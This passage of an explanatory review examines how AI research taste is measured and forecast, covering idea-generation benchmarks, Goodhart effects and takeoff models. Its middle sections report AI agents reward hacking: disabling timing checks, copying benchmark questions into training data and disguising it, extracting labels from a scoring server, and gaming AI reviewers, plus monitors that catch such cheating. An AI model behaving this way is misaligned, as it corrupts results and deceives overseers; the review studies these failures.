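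An idea gets the score of the best paper that it closely resembles, or 0 if it resembles none. The ideas written with access to papers averaged 0.297, and the others averaged 0.119. A judge model rated the two groups almost the same, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. It gave 8 out of 10 to an idea that was too vague to match any paper, which was to apply game theory to groups of AI systems.

Among the ideas written with access to papers, those that the judge considered more novel tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.29). Jiang concludes that language models overrate ideas that merely sound new. But Jiang acknowledges that a truly unusual idea would also tend to score low, because the score depends on resemblance to published work.

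The score probably depends mostly on where similar papers appeared and little on citations. A few papers have so many citations that most others score near 0 on the citation scale. A conference paper with 1% as many citations as the leader scores 0.406, and the median for the ideas written with access to papers was 0.403. The model's training data also ran to December 2023, so it may have included some of the papers the model was supposed to anticipate. This affects both groups of ideas, so it is less of a problem when comparing them.

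*IdeaTaste* applies the same approach to whole research communities. It collected the literature of four areas of AI up to the end of 2025, had agents write more than 90,000 proposals from it, and compared the proposals with papers from January to August 2026. The human baseline was how closely the 2026 papers resembled one another. On average, the agents reached 26% of this baseline for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. Producing up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap.

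The agents matched researchers' problems and motivations more often than their approaches. For example, a 2026 paper and an agent's proposal both addressed the delay in a type of model that has to keep fetching parts of itself from slower memory. The paper's method was to retrain the component that picks the parts, so that it would reuse recent ones. The agent proposed predicting which parts the model would need and fetching them early, without changing the model. Both might work, so a proposal that doesn't match the researchers' approach may be a different solution to the same problem.

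Matching more ideas also didn't mean producing better ones. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most ideas but received the lowest ratings from human reviewers. The human level may also be too high a standard, because someone writing in August 2026 could respond to work from that spring, while the agents could read nothing later than 2025.

The developers therefore asked eleven reviewers to assess 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing their source. The table gives average scores out of 100.

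| Quality | 2026 papers | All agents | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 | 75.0 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 | 63.5 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | 67.2 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | 61.7 |

The gap in expected success was 15 points for proposals that matched a paper and 26 for those that matched none. This is some evidence that the agents' unusual ideas were mostly weaker, rather than opportunities the community had missed. However, reviewers thought 86% of the proposals were AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, and this suspicion may have lowered their ratings. The 2026 papers also had an advantage because they were written after it was clear which ideas had worked.

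The six models were mostly small or inexpensive ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and each agent had only 20 steps for reading and writing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher on contribution than the papers did, so the strongest models might do considerably better than these averages.

### What people fix in advance

In some of METR's latest tests, people specify much less of the work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities AI research depends on are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that models are still weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems,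 and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Designing a test is close to real problem selection, because a useful test has to measure something that matters and that existing tests miss. The result would be easier to interpret if we also knew what share of human designs the same staff consider useful, since they might reject most of those too.

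These tests differ in how much people decide before the model starts, and in who or what marks the result.

| Test | What people had already chosen | What the model chose | How its choices were marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Problem, data and score | Experiments and conclusions | Score on hidden data |
| TasteVal with the score withheld | Problem and data | Experiments, conclusions and a way to measure progress | Score on hidden data |
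| Anthropic's next-step test | Problem and all earlier steps | One step | Model that saw how the session ended |
| Hall and Myers' test | Field, type of study and 22 examples | Question and design | Human and AI graders |
| *HindSight* | Topic, and for half the ideas a starting paper | Problem and method | Citations and conferences of similar later papers |
| *IdeaTaste* | Research area and sometimes a topic | Problem and method | Resemblance to later papers, and human reviewers |
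| METR's design task | The purpose of the test | What to measure and how | METR's staff |

Models do better when people have fixed the problem than when the models have to choose it, but the marking also differs. Every test that leaves the problem open relies on opinions or on resemblance to published work, so a low mark could come from a poor choice or from poor marking. The two versions of TasteVal avoid this difficulty because they differ only in the information the Researcher receives. Withholding the score roughly halved the models' efficiency. Hall and Myers also had the same graders mark both halves of each proposal, but those graders agreed less about the questions than about the other half.

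A fairer test of problem selection would let models and experts each choose a problem within the same field and budget, have one team carry out all the projects, and ask reviewers to compare the results without knowing who chose each problem. The comparison would still depend on reviewers' opinions, but they would be judging completed work rather than proposals.

### Who sets the direction at OpenAI

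According to OpenAI's internal records, its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation in August 2026, but people still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. The company's research "intern" carries out well-defined tasks, and OpenAI hopes to have a fuller automated researcher by March 2028.

Agents also needed help with tasks that people had defined. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An intervention may correct a poor decision or only supply a password or a missing fact, so this figure doesn't show how often the agents' judgment failed.

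OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens. This is weak evidence about who makes the decisions, because a decision takes few words. If an agent writes a 500-token plan and then 500,000 tokens of code to carry it out, planning accounts for 0.1% of its output, even if the agent chose the whole direction of the project. A more useful record would include who first suggested each experiment, whether a person changed it, and what the result was.

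## What happens when a measure of research value becomes the target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. Research value is measured by proxies such as citations or judges' ratings. A proxy that ranks ordinary papers fairly well may still fail when an AI system produces thousands of ideas and keeps the highest-scoring ones. How badly it fails depends on the kind of errors in the proxy and whether anyone can deliberately increase them.

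### True value plus error

A proxy score *U* can be written as the idea's true value *V* plus an error *X*:

*U* = *V* + *X*

Suppose *V* and *X* are independent and follow bell curves around zero, with standard deviations σ_V and σ_X. The best estimate of an idea's value is then some fraction *k* of its score. To find *k*, note that if *kU* has captured everything the score reveals about value, the remainder, *V* − *kU*, must have no correlation with *U*:

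σ_V² − *k*(σ_V² + σ_X²) = 0

*k* = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

If errors vary as much as values do, *k* is 1/2, so an idea that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. If the standard deviation of the errors is twice that of the values, *k* is 1/5 and the same idea is worth 0.8. The score overstates the idea's value, but ideas with higher scores are still better on average, so choosing more strictly always helps.

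Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a score's errors are heavy-tailed and independent of value, and value itself has a much lighter tail, then as the cut-off score rises, the average value of the ideas above it falls back to the average of all ideas. This happens because extreme values are so much rarer than extreme errors that almost all extreme scores come from extreme errors.

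The table shows the average true value of the selected ideas when true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The normal errors also have a standard deviation of 1. The heavy-tailed errors follow Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, so they are usually about as small as the normal errors but occasionally much larger.

| Ideas selected by score | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
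|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 10 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Top 1 in 100 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

With heavy-tailed errors, a laboratory that searched a thousand times harder would end up with worse ideas.

But research value is probably heavy-tailed too. If value and error had the same heavy tail, an extreme score would be about equally likely to come from either. About half of a laboratory's top-scoring ideas would then be breakthroughs, which would be an excellent result. Kwa and colleagues also tested two openly available reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. However, those models rate chat answers, not research, and Kwa and colleagues think that real errors are probably not independent of value.

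### Lucky scores and gamed scores

Choosing the highest scores favors lucky measurement errors, even when nobody is trying to cheat. METR (2026) ran AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Training times vary slightly between identical runs, so the best time so far can improve through luck alone. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make steady progress, but their final programs were no faster than the starting program when METR retested them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder.

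Gaming a measure adds new errors to it. Suppose an hour of research adds 1 point to both a paper's value and its score, while an hour of polishing adds 2 points to the score and nothing to the value. An author with ten hours who wants the highest score will spend all ten polishing. Repeating the measurement removes luck, but the polished paper will score well every time. A measure's past accuracy is also a poor guide, because authors had less reason to polish before it became the target.

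### Citations, p-values and benchmarks

Human researchers have responded to targets in the same way. After a 2010 reform, Italy made citation counts part of the requirements for academic promotion. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, found that the share of citations to Italian papers coming from within Italy then rose unusually fast. The rise is consistent with researchers citing themselves and their colleagues more, though national figures can't show who did so deliberately.

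Many journals have treated a p-value below 0.05 as the mark of a real finding. The p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong if there is no effect, so a researcher who runs 20 independent tests on pure noise has a 64% chance of at least one passing. In *Star Wars: The Empirics Strike Back* (2016), Brodeur and colleagues examined about 50,000 tests in three leading economics journals and found too few p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and too many just below 0.05. Journals' preference for significant results could not fully explain the pattern. They estimated that 10% to 20% of the tests that narrowly passed would have missed the threshold without some inflation of the results.

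Chasing a benchmark has sometimes done less harm. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) collected new test images for a benchmark that researchers had competed on for years. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, though the paper suggests the new images were probably a little harder. The models that did best on the old images generally did best on the new ones, so the benchmark was still useful for ranking models.

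### Research agents that exploit the score

AI agents game scores too, and can try far more ways to do it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the step needed to time the program properly. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan was what the user intended, it answered no every time. Such behavior, called reward hacking, was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks as on a set of mostly software tasks, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring function in the research tasks.

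*PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents ten hours to train small language models to do well on a particular benchmark. An AI auditor flagged 23 cases in which agents had added the benchmark's questions, or close copies of them, to the training data. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score and also the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. In one run it renamed the functions in copied test problems, which made the copying harder to spot. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest average score and no flags, so a high score didn't require cheating.

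In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in the data. In one task, many rows come from the same user or device, and each user or device adds its own fixed amount to the number the agent must predict. An agent can look up that amount for users and devices it has seen, which raises its public score but doesn't help on hidden data from new ones. Across seven agents and three tasks, the judges classed 57.1% of final solutions as reward hacking. That figure depends partly on what counts as reward hacking. In half of the runs, agents were asked only for the best public score, and looking up known users would be reasonable if the same users were going to appear again.

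Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researchers also found loopholes. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Some changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. Others trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that happened to score best and used it to train the next. On coding problems, agents ran the proposed solutions to see which worked, so they didn't need the weak model's labels. The human researchers had not predicted any of these hacks. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring in effect turned their test set into a validation set. The agents' score of 0.97 therefore probably overstates what their best method would achieve on fresh data, although its success on mathematics suggests that much of the gain was real.

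### Papers written for AI reviewers

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, gave a language model a paper and its AI review, and asked it to rewrite the paper. One rewrite raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points with no new science. Rewriting also made papers more alike. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) repeated such rewriting in a loop, using the AI reviewer's comments to search for the presentation it scored highest, and the method worked on several reviewer models. Some of the gain in scores may be deserved, since clearer writing helps readers.

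*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that the organisers of a conference for papers written by AI found attempts to manipulate the AI reviewers in two submissions.

### When the judge is also the teacher

If the judge that trained an idea generator also rates its ideas, a higher score shows only that training worked, because the generator may have learned the judge's mistakes. Tong and colleagues avoided this by having other language models rate the ideas from Scientific Thinker, which was trained with Scientific Judge. Its high win rate therefore can't come from quirks that only Scientific Judge has.

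It could still come from quirks that language models share. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. Averaging three such reviewers would raise the correlation with human scores to about 0.18, and averaging an unlimited number would raise it only to

0.15 / √0.49 ≈ 0.21

Averaging AI reviewers' scores does not remove the errors they share, just as with human reviewers. But some of what the AI reviewers agree on may be quality that people miss.

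A similar problem affects *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), which reports that papers from The AI Scientist got better as the underlying models improved. The team scored the papers with its own Automated Reviewer, which it had checked against conference decisions on ordinary submissions. That check doesn't show how well the reviewer judges papers by AI systems, which may get better at writing papers that sound good faster than they get better at research.

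People sometimes disagree with AI judges about AI-written papers. *LLM-REVal* (2025) took the 15 pairs in which AI reviewers most favoured the AI-written paper over a human-written one, and asked people to choose. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the AI paper in 33.3%. But the AI reviewers' errors are likely to be largest in the pairs where they most favoured one paper, so people might agree with them more often on typical pairs.

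### Testing on fresh outcomes

The most direct remedy is to test the chosen ideas again, using a measure the system has not optimised for. If ideas that scored 4 average 2 on an independent rerun, about half of their original score was luck.

METR's retests of the speedrun programs did this, as did the hidden data in BAITBENCH. In the classification task, solutions that the judges classed as hacking typically lost 25 percentage points of accuracy on the hidden data, while the others lost half a point. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this comparison doesn't independently test their verdicts.

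Fresh data helps only if it doesn't contain the same loophole. Wen and colleagues set aside test questions that were harder or came from different sources, but the agents' shortcuts in mathematics and coding worked on those too. They now recommend testing on entirely new datasets. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of cheating on programming tasks, found that hidden tests detected little that an AI judge could not. The answers also have to be kept from the models. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that some models looked up benchmark answers online, and that blocking a site that hosted many of the benchmarks lowered performance by about 15%.

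In the follow-up on ten kinds of bad behaviour, Anthropic tested the agents' best methods on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the methods still worked. This is good evidence against simple overfitting, though the new benchmarks are also proxies.

Getting fresh outcomes for research ideas, or fresh labels for a judge, requires carrying out some of the ideas. Retraining helped Gong, Li and Zhou's models keep up with changing standards, but nobody had been writing pitches to score well with those models, so this isn't evidence that retraining stops gaming. Correcting Scientific Judge's errors about Scientific Thinker's ideas would require testing those ideas and adding the results to the judge's training data.

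### Adding a different kind of check

A second judge is more useful if it checks for something the first one doesn't. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, had an agent design benchmarks that would be hard for other agents. An agent optimizing only for difficulty could write impossible tasks, so a language model also checked whether each benchmark was valid and feasible. In one run, this check rejected the hardest version so far, on which the main solver scored 47.4 out of 100. A later version passed every check, and the main solver scored only 43.5 on it. A model that had played no part in the process scored 39.1, so the difficulty extended beyond the models the agent had designed the benchmark against.

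The check was not fully independent, because the same model designed the benchmarks and judged their quality. People had also supplied detailed instructions and source material. When the agent chose everything itself, Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 on the resulting benchmark, so the benchmark was far too easy to be useful.

### Limiting how hard the system optimises

Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour during training. Kwa and colleagues show that this may not help if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. If a model gives an answer scoring 10,000 once in every thousand attempts, its average score rises by about 10, even if it behaves as before the other 999 times. The penalty can be small because it depends on how much behaviour changes overall. Capping the reward prevents this. Scientific Thinker's reward is already capped, since an idea can't win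 more than all of its comparisons. But a model trained on a capped reward can still learn a habit that the judge slightly overrates every time.

Wen and colleagues tried limiting the number of submissions, but this suppressed the hacks only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Agents rationed their submissions and kept using the hacks at practical limits.

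Telling agents not to cheat has had mixed results. In BAITBENCH, a warning against leaks and similar shortcuts lowered the hacking rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the change came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. However, in early experiments with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, Li and colleagues found that agents rarely cheated when the instructions explicitly prohibited it. These experiments used newer models and different tasks, so it's unclear which made the difference.

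### Auditing the work

An auditor can read what the agent did instead of relying on the agent's score. Li and colleagues tested AI auditors on 169 research logs that contained cheating. The typical log had 264 commands, one of them a hack. The best auditor, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.9 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed hacks and false alarms. Another model had inserted the hacks in 128 of the logs, so those hacks may not be typical of what agents do on their own.

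In its follow-up study, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 to check about 1,600 transcripts and found attempted cheating in 39 of them (2.4%). Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most cases because the agents usually revealed their intentions in their written reasoning, but warns that future models may not. METR says that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it could teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. It suggests fixing the loophole in the scoring code instead.

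Human experts can also judge whether an honest improvement is worth having. METR showed the best models' speedrun contributions to the contest's maintainer, who considered only about 70% of them suitable to add to the project. Someone who knows a project that well can review a few dozen contributions, but not the thousands that a large group of agents could produce.

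## What research taste does in models of AI progress

If AI systems get better at choosing experiments, AI research speeds up, and the faster research may produce systems that choose better still. Several forecasts of AI progress depend on the strength of this loop, so forecasters have had to put a number on taste. They usually multiply two quantities:

research effort = value per experiment × number of experiments

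Taste determines how valuable each experiment is, while coding speed and computing power determine how many experiments a company can run. Once the company's processors are always busy, faster coding adds nothing, but doubling taste still doubles research effort.

### AI 2027's estimate

*AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how fast this could happen without more computing power for training. Their first milestone is a superhuman coder, which does all the coding in AI research as well as the best engineers, but much faster. The next is a superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best people at choosing experiments and interpreting results. They guessed that the coder would make software progress 5 times as fast, and the researcher 25 times as fast.

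One way to reach the figure of 25 is to start with a company whose researchers all work 30 times as fast but have no extra processors. Each researcher then has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated from informal polls that this would cut progress per hour of work to about 22% of normal, making the company about 7 times as fast overall. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best. Then they roughly halved the result, because copies of one system share blind spots, and got 26.

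The factor of 2.5 came from a survey of eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The median answer was that a company where everyone was as good as its best researcher would progress 6.25 times as fast as one where everyone was average. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a real company is about halfway between the two, so they used the square root of 6.25. Experiment selection alone accounted for a factor of 3.25 in the survey.

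They also assumed that the best possible AI system could choose experiments at least 1,000 times as well as the best people, because they saw no sign that humans are near a limit. If we measure taste as a compute multiplier, such a system would need 2.4 minutes of processor time to match what an expert achieves with 40 hours. But if the final training run takes two hours, the multiplier can't exceed 20. A much better researcher might get around this by learning the same thing from far smaller experiments, or might find results that the expert would never reach.

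### The AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues replaced this forecast in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which has three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher, whose taste matches the top human researcher's. In the third, AI systems improve themselves without human help until they reach superintelligence or run into limits.

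The model gives the median researcher a taste of 1 and the best researcher in a thousand, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, a taste of 3.7. AI systems replace the researchers they surpass, and the company's taste is the average of everyone who remains. Averaging may give too little weight to the best researchers, who often choose directions for everyone else.

AI taste rises with effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Each doubling of effective compute moves AI taste up by the same number of standard deviations. As a result, taste grows in proportion to effective compute raised to some power *m*. Software efficiency, *S*, then grows according to

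growth rate of *S* = (taste × experiments) / *S*^β

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If computing power and the number of experiments stay fixed, effective compute rises only through *S*, so taste is proportional to *S*^*m*. The growth rate is therefore proportional to

*S*^(*m* − β)

If *m* is larger than β, taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, and progress accelerates through better taste alone. The model's developers call this a taste-only singularity. Each doubling of taste takes

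2^(β/*m* − 1)

times as long as the one before. The median case in December 2025 had *m* at 0.248 and β at 0.315, so each doubling took about a fifth longer than the last. With Lifland's estimates, 38% of the model's simulated runs had a taste-only singularity. Many of the others still reached superintelligence within several years, because computing power kept growing.

The developers revised some of their estimates in 2026. The table shows how much the model's result depends on whose median estimates are used. The last column assumes that ideas get harder to find at the December rate.

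| Whose estimates | Speed at which AI taste improves (the model's scale) | Best researcher compared with median | Each doubling of taste compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 times | 21% longer |
| Lifland, 2026 | 2.3 | 4 times | 7% longer |
| Brendan Halstead, 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 times | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | 3 | 4 times | 11% shorter |

These three developers work together and have seen much the same evidence, but their estimates differ on whether progress would slow down or speed up.

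### Beyond the human range

The model's next milestone is a superintelligent AI researcher. It exceeds the best human by twice as much as the best human exceeds the median, which puts it about nine standard deviations above the median. If three standard deviations make a researcher 3.7 times as valuable, nine give

3.7³ ≈ 51

Critics of the model question this step, since nobody has observed a researcher nine standard deviations above the median. The developers' survey of 12 people suggests that each standard deviation adds about the same percentage within the human range, but it can't show what happens above that range. The model includes an upper limit on taste, so the curve eventually flattens.

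Cubing the gap between the best and median researchers magnifies errors in the estimate of that gap. If the best researcher were only twice as good as the median, the same rule would give a factor of 8 at nine standard deviations. With the *AI 2027* survey's figure of 6.25, which includes skills other than taste, it would give a factor of 244.

The 3.7 figure is plausible but perhaps high. In the Q-model of physicists' careers, a scientist 3.1 standard deviations above the median in lasting ability gets about 4.1 times as many citations for a project of the same potential. But that ability includes more than taste. If AI researchers vary as much as physicists do, a 3.7-fold difference from taste alone would mean that other abilities contribute little.

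### Putting TasteVal into the model

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* directly measures how quickly part of AI research taste improves. To use this measurement in forecasts, they compared each model's compute multiplier with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability. Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, whereas Kokotajlo's estimates implied a doubling about every 8 points.

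| Result in the AI Futures Model | Kokotajlo's estimates | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

A rough calculation shows why the change is so large. About half the runs speed up when taste doubles every 8 points, so this calculation assumes that successive doublings take equal time in that case. If taste instead doubles every 4.6 points, each doubling would take about 25% less time than the last. If the first took six months, the next two would take 4.5 and 3.3 months.

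Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The 95% interval for the 4.6 estimate runs from 3.1 to 8.8, so it includes the 8 that Kokotajlo had already assumed. Before December 2025 the multiplier doubled only every 15.7 points, and at that rate each doubling would take almost twice as long as the last. The higher probability of a singularity therefore depends on a trend seen in less than a year of data continuing for several years.

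Their most doubtful assumption is that problem selection, which TasteVal doesn't measure, improves as fast as experimental taste. Suppose the two matter equally, so that doubling both doubles overall taste, while doubling only one raises it by 41%. If problem selection improved half as fast as experimental taste, overall taste would double every 6.1 points. If problem selection didn't improve at all, overall taste would double every 9.2 points, slower than Kokotajlo's original estimate. Hall and Myers found that AI systems' study designs had improved much more than their research questions, so problem selection could plausibly improve more slowly than experimental taste.

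Jaffe and Sherburn also assume that taste improves as fast in a large company's research as on small tasks with quick, reliable scores. Their experiment with hidden scores offers some support, since an older and a newer model lost about the same share of their efficiency. A constant loss would delay progress by about one doubling without slowing the trend. With two models and four tasks, though, the experiment could easily have missed a difference in the trend.

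### When progress sustains itself

Economists have approached the same question without a separate number for taste. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more researchers or computing power. Their condition uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Three of these must multiply to more than 1:

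return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on AI capability > 1

They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research inputs. Both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. They estimate the third quantity at 6.5, which means that multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points on the Epoch index. The middle quantity must therefore exceed

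1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.154

so each extra point of capability has to add about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore have met the condition if switching from one to the other had made its research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model whose effect on productivity was unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. This is below 15%, even though they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

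The threshold is less certain than this comparison suggests. One cited estimate has software efficiency growing tenfold a year. If research inputs still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the 9% estimate would already exceed it. But research inputs may also have grown faster. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

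In this calculation, better AI helps by making AI researchers more productive, and the economists leave taste to future work. Jaffe and Sherburn add a second effect, in which better taste gets more progress out of each experiment. Since the multiplier doubles every 4.6 points, this effect is worth

0.693 / 4.6 ≈ 0.151

per point, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The condition becomes

γ × (share of spending on AI researchers) + 0.151 × (share on experiments that AI directs) > 0.154

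where γ is the gain in an AI researcher's productivity from each point of capability. Cunningham and colleagues put it between 0.15 and 0.3. The table applies the formula to four invented budgets, with AI directing all the experiments.

| Human researchers | AI researchers | Experiments | Total if γ = 0.15 | Total if γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.150 | 0.225 |
| None | 1/10 | 9/10 | 0.151 | 0.166 |
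| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0.100 | 0.125 |

Only the two fully automated laboratories pass 0.154, and only with the higher γ. Without the effect of taste, neither would pass. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that a fully automated laboratory needs a γ above about 0.21 for almost any division of its budget. So in this model taste can determine whether a laboratory passes 0.154, but mostly after people have left the process, and a company that still needs people to choose its problems may not pass.

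The calculation also requires that the two effects don't overlap. If γ already includes part of the benefit of choosing better experiments, adding 0.151 counts that part twice. The 0.151 is also uncertain, with a range of 0.08 to 0.22 based on the interval for TasteVal's rate.

### Low-hanging fruit

In these models, an AI system's skill speeds up research for as long as people use the system. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), by contrast, compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot soon picks every apple it can reach, and more robots of the same height add little. Further progress requires a taller robot, which represents a stronger model or one with better tools.

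One estimate, based on a loose reading of the evidence in March 2026, is that an agent can do the equivalent of about a month of professional work on one optimisation problem. Suppose a company gets three new models a year, and each adds a month of progress on an algorithm before it stalls. The company then gains three extra months of progress a year, however many copies it runs. If AI instead permanently doubled the pace of research, the company would gain twelve extra months a year.

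TasteVal provides evidence for both sides of this disagreement. In 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs, the submission still improved after the first 30 of 40 hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's runs, so the newer model takes longer to run out of improvements. But Jaffe and Sherburn attribute progress on their tasks mainly to tuning and adapting known methods, which are the easiest gains in research. An agent could be very good at finding these gains and still slow down once they run out.

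Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar effect when AI can improve only part of a system. Suppose half the cost of training comes from parts that AI can optimise, and the other half from parts that need new ideas. Making the first half ten times cheaper would cut the total cost by a factor of 1.8, and making it free would cut the total by a factor of only 2. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI could also improve the second half.

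### Other bottlenecks

Taste may matter less if something else limits research first. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) identifies three main influences on how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Better taste relieves a shortage of computing power for experiments but doesn't supply missing data.

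Better taste may not fully replace training compute either. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that new algorithms have helped large models more than small ones. If that continues, a company may need larger training runs to benefit fully from its discoveries, while a taste-only singularity assumes no extra computing power. Companies also have to train a new model before they can use many software improvements. This delay was added to the AI Futures Model in 2026, which made very fast progress less likely in its forecasts.

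In some research, there may also be little that taste can predict. The draft essay *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025) compares research ideas to points on a landscape, where height shows how good each idea is. If every height is independent and random, earlier experiments give no information about the next idea, so even a superintelligent researcher has to test ideas one by one. If nearby ideas tend to have similar heights, a good researcher can infer where to look. TasteVal's results suggest that its tasks have such structure, since some researchers reached the same score as others with far less computing. It is unknown how much more of this structure a system well above human level could exploit.

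One forecast does without a separate measure of taste altogether. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It treats early research taste as an extension of the planning that coding requires and ignores later improvements in taste. If AI automates a fraction *f* of the work and people do the rest, human labour becomes

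1 / (1 − *f*)

times as productive. This is 20 times at 95% automation and 100 times at 99%.

METR's forecast still depends on research taste. If people still had to choose the problems, and this took 5% of the original work, the speed-up could never exceed 20 times. METR allows automation to reach 99%, which in effect assumes that AI takes over most of these decisions too. The forecast excludes any further speed-up from superhuman taste, which METR says could make progress faster than its model predicts.

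### Measured and guessed numbers

The numbers in these models differ greatly in how well anyone has measured them.

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of software efficiency on capability | 6.5 | Scores and training compute of many models |
| Yearly growth in software efficiency | 3 times, with other estimates from 1.5 to 10 | Mostly public data on older models |
| Capability points for experimental taste to double | 4.6 (3.1–8.8) | Eight TasteVal tasks |
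| Gain in an AI researcher's productivity per point (γ) | 0.15–0.3 | Older studies of other tasks |
| Best researcher's taste compared with the median | 3.7–4.35 times | Judgment and small surveys |
| Share of spending on AI researchers | Unknown | Companies haven't published it |
| Speed at which problem selection improves | Same as experimental taste | Assumption |
| Taste nine standard deviations above the median | About 50 times | Extrapolation |
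| Best possible experiment selection compared with the best human | At least 1,000 times | Guess |

Companies could replace some of these guesses with data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. They also suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, to see how well one can replace the other. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.
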